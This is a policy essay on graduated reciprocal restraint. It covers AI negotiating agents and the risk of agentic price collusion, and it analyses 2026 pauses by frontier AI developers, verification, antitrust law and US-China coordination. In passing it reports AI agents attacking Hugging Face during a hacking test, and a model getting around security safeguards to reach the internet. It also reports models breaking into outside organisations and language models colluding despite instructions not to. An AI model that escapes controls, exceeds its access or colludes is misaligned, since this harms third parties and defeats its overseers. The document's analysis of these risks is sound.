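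Agents that independently settle on high prices, as in the experiments, are a harder problem because there may be no agreement to find. The CMA has begun calling this "agentic collusion". It also lists "predictable agent" behaviour as a risk, according to Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices*, because algorithms that react predictably make it easier for competitors to coordinate without an agreement. In November 2026 Singapore's competition authority warned that AI systems could learn to coordinate prices (Xinhua, *Singapore watchdog flags AI risks to competition, consumers*, 2026).

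An agent in a bidding war is safest holding back only when doing so benefits its client even if no rival responds. Bidding less than a slot is worth is ordinary good business. A cut that makes sense only if rivals match it relies on them to coordinate, and a company that instructed its agent to make such cuts would have trouble explaining why.

### What an agent may give up without asking

Under the common law of agency, human agents must stay within their authority and follow their principal's lawful instructions. Software has no legal duties, so responsibility falls on the people and companies that supply and use it. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in Britain in November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that ordinary consumer law applied, including the duties to protect customers' interests and act in good faith. Those duties bind Meta, but how much the agent may concede for a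 user still depends on what the user has told it.

Everyday instructions leave unclear whether an agent may hold back. An agent told to get the best price today can't justify a concession that might pay off next month. An instruction to maximise profit over the year could justify one, but it wouldn't limit how much the agent may lose while finding out whether the concession works.

A client can settle this in the mandate by setting a concession budget, the most the agent may lose in total on unmatched steps. The mandate should also specify which terms the agent may trade, how large a single step can be, how long the other side has to respond and what counts as a response. Within those limits, the agent can act without asking the client.

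The agent should check with its principal before taking any step that is irreversible, exceeds a limit or involves a term outside its mandate. It should also check if a competitor suggests a deal, and not reply in the meantime, because a reply could itself be evidence of an agreement. Bichler and colleagues mention vendors' designs in which a shop's agent prepares price changes and waits for a person to approve them. Nobody can approve each bid in an advertising auction that lasts a fraction of a second, so the mandate must also say what the agent does when it can't get an answer. Usually it should keep to the last approved terms.

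Writing these limits into the agent's prompt may not be enough. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested companies run by language models in a market where they could divide up products among themselves. Lee reports that telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but enforcement from outside the models did. A budget is likewise safer in the bidding software, which can block a bid, than in the prompt, where the model may weigh it against other goals.

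### When rivals learn the rule

A rival that works out an agent's limits can plan around them. In the dollar auction, if Bob learns that Ann's agent will stop at $60, he can bid $65 and take the prize. If an agent gets a new $300 budget each month for unmatched concessions, a patient rival can benefit every month without conceding anything in return. The budget should therefore cover the whole relationship, and the agent should need permission to renew it.

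The agent can keep the size of its budget secret and still be open about each step it offers. Osgood's method needs that openness, but it is legally risky between competitors. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's advice that companies should not disclose anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could see the disclosure as communication with competitors.

### A lawful mandate, worked through

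Graduated restraint is legally much safer between a buyer and a seller, where bargaining over terms is normal. Suppose a chain of garden shops fines its pot supplier for every late delivery. The supplier responds by keeping a large spare stock and charging the shops for it, and the shops then make the fines stricter.

Each day of grace on deliveries would cost the shops $500 a month in lost sales and save the supplier $2,000 in storage. If the shops give a day and the supplier takes $1,500 off the monthly bill, the shops gain $1,000 and the supplier $500. The shops' AI agent receives this mandate:

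- It may offer days of grace, one month at a time, and may trade them only for price cuts.
- It may lose no more than $1,000 in total, after counting price cuts that have already appeared on a bill.
- It may give one day at first, add one more only after a full match, and must ask before going above two.
- If the supplier pays for only some of the days, the agent offers only that many next month. If it pays for none, the agent may offer one day again while its budget lasts.
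- If the owner doesn't answer a request within two working days, the agent stays at its last approved level.
- It may not discuss the shops' retail prices or any other retailer's terms.

The first five months might go like this.

| Month | Days of grace | Cost to the shops | Price cut received | Running balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $500 | $0 | −$500 |
| 2 | 1 | $500 | $1,500 | +$500 |
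| 3 | 2 | $1,000 | $3,000 | +$2,500 |
| 4 | 2 | $1,000 | $1,500 | +$3,000 |
| 5 | 1 | $500 | $1,500 | +$4,000 |

After the first month the agent has $500 of its budget left, enough for only one more try. If the supplier had ignored that try too, the agent would have stopped. Before month 4 the agent asks to offer a third day, gets no reply and stays at two. That month the supplier pays for only one of its two days, which raises its own gain from $1,000 to $2,500. The agent could afford to overlook this, but then the supplier would learn that half a payment is enough, so the agent offers one day in month 5.

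The last item in the mandate keeps the agent from bargaining over subjects that could harm other retailers or shoppers. If the supplier sold pots directly to the public, it would also be a competitor, and the owner should get legal advice before letting the agent offer anything.

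## Can matched restraint slow the race to build more capable AI?

In 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI systems held back some of their own work, and in one case a rival clearly followed. The gaps between these companies are small. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

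In June neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was offering to go first. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments should set the rules. Anthropic also warned that one developer slowing down alone could make things worse if less cautious rivals kept going (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). By the end of November both companies had stopped some training without any agreement.

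Osgood called for a low-risk first step that one side announces in advance, that invites the other side to reciprocate, and that the other side can verify. Few of the year's moves met all of these conditions.

### Pauses that followed incidents

Both of OpenAI's pauses came after its own systems had misbehaved. In July, a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking skills. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In September, one of OpenAI's internal models got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI responded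 by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models.

OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But pausing to fix a fault gives rivals little evidence that a company would pause to reassure them, and OpenAI did not ask other companies to pause too.

Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training in August, after its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time, and that Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment. The two rivals slowed down in the same month, but each was dealing with its own accidents, so the timing is little evidence of reciprocity.

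### Moves that asked for an answer

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September, proposed that developers give teams of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. These embedded evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this at once and called on governments to make other leading developers match it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would do so. By early December OpenAI had announced at least some form of embedded evaluators, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*, an issue of his AI newsletter.

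Anthropic's second move was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which Amodei (2026) disclosed on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from large amounts of data. Amodei said that the delay did not follow an incident, and that Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. The company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

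Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. A short voluntary wait followed by a longer one for everyone would be close to Osgood's pattern of a small step alone and a larger one together.

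A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, to be loosened as safety methods improve, and shared standards that developers must meet before passing each threshold. They announced no new pause. Their concession was to publish perplexity, a commercially sensitive measure of their models' progress. OpenAI's chief scientist had presented the measure on 22 November, so the disclosure was probably not a response to Anthropic's delay.

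| Move in 2026 | What led to it | An invitation? | Limited? | Visible from outside? | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | No | Yes, two weeks | Only through the company's word | Did not ask for a match |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | A model's unauthorised internet access | No | No end date announced | Only through the company's word | Did not ask for a match |
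| Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators, September | Rapid progress and the Hugging Face attack | Yes, through governments | Yes, it gives up access and little speed | Partly, through the evaluators | Yes, by OpenAI |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, 30 November | Its own higher standard | Only through a proposed law | At least six weeks, and it may extend | Barely | No new delay from OpenAI |
| OpenAI publishes perplexity, November | The wish for a shared measure | Yes, to all leading developers | Yes, it gives up information | The figures are, their accuracy isn't | Amodei welcomed it |

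The evaluator pledge fits Osgood's rules best and is the only move that a rival clearly matched. But a company that admits evaluators loses some privacy while keeping its place in the race, so a match is weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down. The pledge is mainly useful because evaluators make later concessions easier to check.

The pretraining delay was a larger concession, though its size is unclear. If a rival is 13 weeks behind and working at the same speed, a full six-week halt would cut the lead to seven weeks. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will recover part of the loss, and may extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January. Anthropic also benefits from the delay, since better security protects an expensive product from theft.

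This makes the delay look rather like Bush's withdrawal of tactical weapons in 1991. Anthropic says it wanted to delay anyway, and a step that benefits whoever takes it is safe but doesn't show much goodwill. The delay also broke Osgood's rule about giving notice. The company's October prospectus listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors five weeks before the public explanation.

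### What the other developers did

*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind also publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay by the evening of the day it appeared, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. Agreeing publicly is easy, and neither laboratory is known to have paused a training run. Google announced its new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, with restricted access at first, Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

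Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He argues that each company can judge for itself when to wait. That may well be true of accidents that harm a company's own customers, but it is less convincing for dangers that fall mostly on everyone else, because the company itself would suffer only a small part of the harm that waiting prevents.

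In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Like the evaluator pledge, it doesn't commit anyone to slow down.

No leading Chinese developer made a comparable public offer, and Chinese companies kept releasing strong models that anyone can download, such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 series in September. This can hardly be called a refusal, since Amodei addressed his invitation to democratic governments and the companies under them. His third step, coordination with China, was a matter for states.

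### Clauses that loosen when rivals do

Two of the companies had already written rules that depend on what their competitors do, but these rules respond to a rival pushing ahead, not to its restraint. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than that developer's.

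Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, if Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay dangerous work until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk or until it loses its lead.

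There is a reasonable case for both clauses. If a reckless company has already released a dangerous system, a careful one may reduce total risk very little by holding back, and it loses the influence of being near the front. In the simple model of concessions, the companies limit their exposure by promising to withdraw.

This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies follow it and judge each other's safeguards too harshly. Suppose two companies both have safeguards worth 10 points, and each underrates the other's by a fifth. If the other seems laxer, each lowers its own safeguards to one point above the level it thinks the other has. The first sees 8 and drops to 9. The second sees 7.2 and drops to 8.2. They continue until both are close to 5, where the drops stop because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5, although neither intended to be careless. OpenAI's requirements to confirm and to announce a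 change would slow this decline, as would evaluators whose reports both companies trust.

Anthropic's clause has a different weakness if everyone adopts it. Only the leader has to wait, until a rival catches up. Both then race, as in one case of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

Neither clause obliges a company to tighten its safeguards again when rivals do. Full reciprocity would also need that commitment. For example, a company could promise to add two weeks to its waiting period for each competitor that adopts a waiting period, up to the 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

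### Should one company stop first?

In the autumn, people who mostly agree that AI might destroy humanity argued about this question. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticised an idea he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, in which companies that take the danger seriously must stop whether or not others will, their worried employees should quit, and worried countries should ban or restrict AI on their own, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

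In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander would prefer a global pause (Plan A) but thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore sees much of humanity's chance in Plan C, in which the most safety-minded companies stay ahead. If those companies shut down their research and their careful staff leave, the race goes on without them. He thinks some steps toward Plan A, including SURA, would weaken Plan C.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied that Alexander had argued against the weakest kind of unilateral pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional or limited one. A leading company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller-scale capability research too. It would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone, and offer to adapt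 it later with other companies and countries. Staff would move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. If the pause didn't cause others to pause, training would resume.

This is graduated reciprocal restraint under another name, except that the first step is large. It also falls outside Alexander's definition because it includes a plan for what happens if the race continues. Irving says Alexander admits this deep in his post.

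Some invented numbers show why a short pause is easier to justify than a permanent stop. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues for racing on by supposing that things go well with a probability of 80% if the careful company gets there first and 60% if a rival does. If we also assume a 95% probability if everybody pauses, a company that stops for good lowers the odds from 80% to 60% unless others follow, so stopping is worthwhile only if the chance that they follow is above about 57%. If the company instead stops for six weeks and then resumes, and the lost time lowers its 80% to 79%, the chance that others follow only needs to be above about 6%.

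The dispute depends on these inputs. Someone who thinks the careful company is no more likely than a rival to get a good outcome should conclude that it loses nothing by stopping, and that it should stop if there is any chance of a match. Alexander can reply that a 6% chance is still too hopeful for a pause that the careless companies would ignore, or that a real pause would lose more than one point. But he would then be arguing about the size of a pause and the chance that rivals would match it, which is a much narrower disagreement than the one about SURA.

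Mowshowitz takes a middle position. He agrees that Plan A is the best plan but uncertain, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. However, he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C on balance. He also thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacks Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). He breaks it into four steps, in which the careful companies race to widen their lead, coordinate a pause among themselves just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. He objects that this amounts to the same plan as that of people who simply want America to win, because in both, people who are sure they are the good side build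 the dangerous system faster. He prefers to ask how the world would look if everyone followed the same rule.

In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, and he accepted that the companies might fail to arrange one. That possibility is a serious problem for Plan C, which asks companies to trust each other for the first time when cheating would benefit them most, with no history of smaller pauses and little chance of a later round. Graduated restraint would let them practise early, when a broken promise would set the others back only weeks. Supporters of Plan C therefore have good reason to want small matched pauses now.

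Amodei says that Anthropic runs a "Race to the Top", in which good practice attracts staff and customers and rivals copy it. He rejects the idea that the company is racing to build safe AI before others build it unsafely. He writes that when new recruits told the companies they had turned down that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies almost always became more interested in that practice. Rivals can match each other this way without trusting each other. This works for practices that job applicants can admire from outside and that require little sacrifice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also pulls others along in the race to superintelligence.

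### Acting on ambiguous evidence

Irving thinks a conditional pause isn't strictly easier for a company to promise than an unconditional one, though people tend to assume it is. He reasons that a conditional promise commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies tend not to do. This counts against his own plan as well as Alexander's.

Events in 2026 mostly support him. OpenAI paused when its own staff found its agents misbehaving, and Anthropic delayed pretraining because it judged its security inadequate. Nobody paused or resumed because of something a competitor had done. OpenAI complained in its November statement of making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

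A company can learn little about whether a rival has paused by watching for new releases. Suppose the company has paused and thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has quietly done the same. Six weeks pass and the rival releases no new model. That would be 95% likely if the rival had paused, but perhaps 70% likely if it hadn't, because models take months to build and test. The company's estimate rises from 30% to about 37%. Now suppose that outside evaluators work at the rival, would notice a secret training run 80% of the time, and report none. The estimate rises to about 74%. In the simple model of concessions, that is enough to justify continuing even the less rewarding kind of concession (a benefit of 1.5 for each unit given up), which requires a two-in-three chance that the rival has paused.

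But companies do act on evidence about rivals when they can see it. Valassis watched its competitor's prices for eight months before it gave up on raising its own. The two clauses on safeguards also rest on judgements about other developers, and OpenAI's depends on a public event, a release. Companies can see a rival's release much more easily than they can see that the rival has refrained from training. So when evidence is ambiguous, a rule for relaxing safeguards is easier to apply than a rule for restraint, and a company that follows the evidence it has will drift towards racing.

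A company can reduce the problem of unclear evidence by pausing first. A company that promises to pause if others do must first judge whether they have, and if the evidence is unclear, nobody ever pauses. When a company instead pauses for a fixed period and resumes unless it sees rivals match it, at least one pause happens, and the company needs to interpret evidence only to decide whether to extend it. The pause must be long enough for rivals to respond. OpenAI agreed to evaluators within a day, but putting such a promise into effect takes much longer, and a rival in the middle of a long training run may need weeks just to stop without wasting the run.

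### Can outsiders confirm a pause?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the November delay happened. Nobody else saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins, and the company decides when its security is good enough. The 14-day wait has the same flaw, because it exempts alignment and security work, and Anthropic decides what counts as that rather than capabilities work.

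The blog's author nevertheless believes that something changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Cold War governments lacked this useful form of verification. Investors can sue a listed company that misdescribes its plans, and staff who know the truth can report it. This check works only on statements specific enough to be false, such as a date.

A true announcement of a delay can also mislead. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the same computing power on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. If so, the delay is real but Anthropic gives up almost nothing. An outsider could tell only by knowing what the company had planned to do, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to see. The same doubt led Washington to reject Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing.

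Anthropic's motives are also hard to separate. It had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and they rose about 7% on the day the essay came out. Tech Trenches takes the rise as a sign that investors did not see six weeks as a cost, but an index provider's decision was also forcing some funds to buy that day.

OpenAI's perplexity figures are an attempt at a common yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model that gives a 1-in-10 chance to each piece that actually comes next has a perplexity of 10. The score also depends on how the model divides up the text. If two models give a word the same 1-in-100 chance, one that treats the word as a single piece scores 100, while one that splits it in two and gives each half a 1-in-10 chance scores 10.

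OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders can't check the published figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code. The company has not said where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" on X, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

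Embedded evaluators are the best available way to verify a pause, since they could see schedules, computing use and internal plans. But their reports can support reciprocity only if they reach the rivals, or at least someone the rivals believe.

### The law on agreeing to go slower

Sharing such information brings competitors close to the subject that gets the most scrutiny under competition law. An agreement between rivals to make less, or to release it later, can be as illegal as an agreement on prices. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) describes a recent example. Customers accused twelve makers of containerboard, who control at least 85% of the market, of raising prices by about 30% in seven rounds. In September a federal judge in Illinois let the case proceed, finding it plausible that the companies had coordinated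 six of the seven rounds. She thought it suggestive that the increases were closely timed and followed public announcements. The customers also allege that three of the companies closed mills to restrict output.

The court decided only that the claims were plausible enough to go forward. Still, the ruling shows how a court might view graduated restraint between companies, in which one competitor publicly announces a step and others soon take a similar one. Two AI developers that paused in this way would want independent reasons on record for each pause. A pause has a much better justification than a price rise because it may prevent harm to people who aren't customers. But American courts have been wary of safety as an excuse for limiting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers had to avoid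 competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public.

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. This explains why he asks governments to compel his competitors to respond, whereas Osgood wanted leaders to invite their opponents to do so. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask for legislation, even legislation that would limit competition, so the lawful way to arrange a matched pause is through Congress. Amodei also says that law is the only way to ensure widespread compliance.

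Going through Congress differs from matched restraint because a law binds every company at once, so none needs to trust another. But a law may take years, as SALT II did. In the meantime, developers can lawfully make and explain unilateral moves that they would be content with even if no rival followed. A government could help sooner by telling companies in advance that it won't treat a narrow exchange of safety commitments as collusion, or by collecting the evaluators' reports itself. The US government can act fast if it chooses to. In June, Parekh writes, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

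### The United States and China

No American law would cover developers in China. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. If they are right, the main obstacle is a lack of confidence between the two governments rather than conflicting interests, and small first steps work best in that situation.

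The US and Chinese governments have so far declined to slow AI by regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, but they have agreed to talk. After President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the second simply an AI dialogue. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either side may train. At the end of November Amodei praised the White House for the incident channel and for encouraging further cooperation.

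Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline ten days after Kennedy's speech in 1963. A hotline carries little risk for either side and helps keep one from taking an accident for an attack, a mistake that wrecks exchanges of concessions. If an AI agent from one country breaks into networks in the other, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the two governments will need a way to explain quickly and credibly what happened.

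Sceptics think China would use an American pause to catch up. Amodei believes that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Others add that a country needs a lead to be able to slow down at the most dangerous moment, and that an early pause that changes nothing would use up some of that lead. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, mocks opponents who keep objecting to a unilateral pause when the other speaker has proposed a mutual one. Its supporter of a pause still takes seriously the worry that China might refuse to agree, or might agree and then secretly defect.

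Secret defection is the more serious kind, as the Soviet Union showed by secretly continuing its weapons program after joining the biological weapons convention. The risk also depends on how long a halt lasts. If the American lead is six to twelve months, a six-week halt would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. That is an acceptable loss for a test of Chinese intentions, but the loss from a year-long halt would not be. This comparison assumes that the lead is real and that China can't steal the model weights. The risk of theft is one reason for Anthropic to improve its security before anyone offers a larger concession.

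Beijing has its own reasons to doubt a mutual freeze, which would hold Chinese developers in second place while the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to them. Reagan objected to Gorbachev's test halt on similar grounds. A rival that is behind will rarely see a freeze as an equal exchange, however sincere the offer. Vitalik's criticism applies with some force, because a plan in which careful American companies build an unbeatable lead and then pause among themselves gives Chinese leaders no concession to match.

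Amodei combines talks with firmness on export controls. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's position as being that America has other means of restraining China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Osgood would have objected, since he thought conciliation and threats destroy each other's credibility. But he also insisted on a secure base from which to take risks, and the lead that chips provide is the nearest thing to one. Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the leader shares its older discoveries and the follower stops competing, might let the leader offer something without weakening that base. Selling the most advanced chips would be a poor first concession, because the United States couldn't take them back.

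Some researchers want to remove the need for trust by changing the hardware. In October, more than two dozen of them proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. A pause would then depend on what each side's machines can do instead of what each side promises to compute, and it would last perhaps ten years. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who helped write the proposal, discuss it in Nautilus. The idea is less fanciful than it sounds because a few companies dominate the supply of the most advanced chips.

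It is still a large step that both governments would have to accept at roughly the same time, and neither is close to doing so. Both countries would also keep the training-capable chips they have already installed, and would be tempted to use them. To approach it gradually, each side might first declare its largest data centres, then let outsiders check how much computing one of those centres uses for training, then halt a single large run for a few weeks. The declarations would mostly reveal what satellites can already see, so they would prove little about intentions, but they would give both governments something to check.

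Who proposes a measure may matter as much as what it contains. Tong Zhao has warned, in discussing anti-satellite tests, that Beijing now resists sensible measures more strongly when Washington proposes them. The warning applies at least as well to AI, which American leaders describe as a race to win. A country without a leading AI developer could propose the first declaration to both governments.
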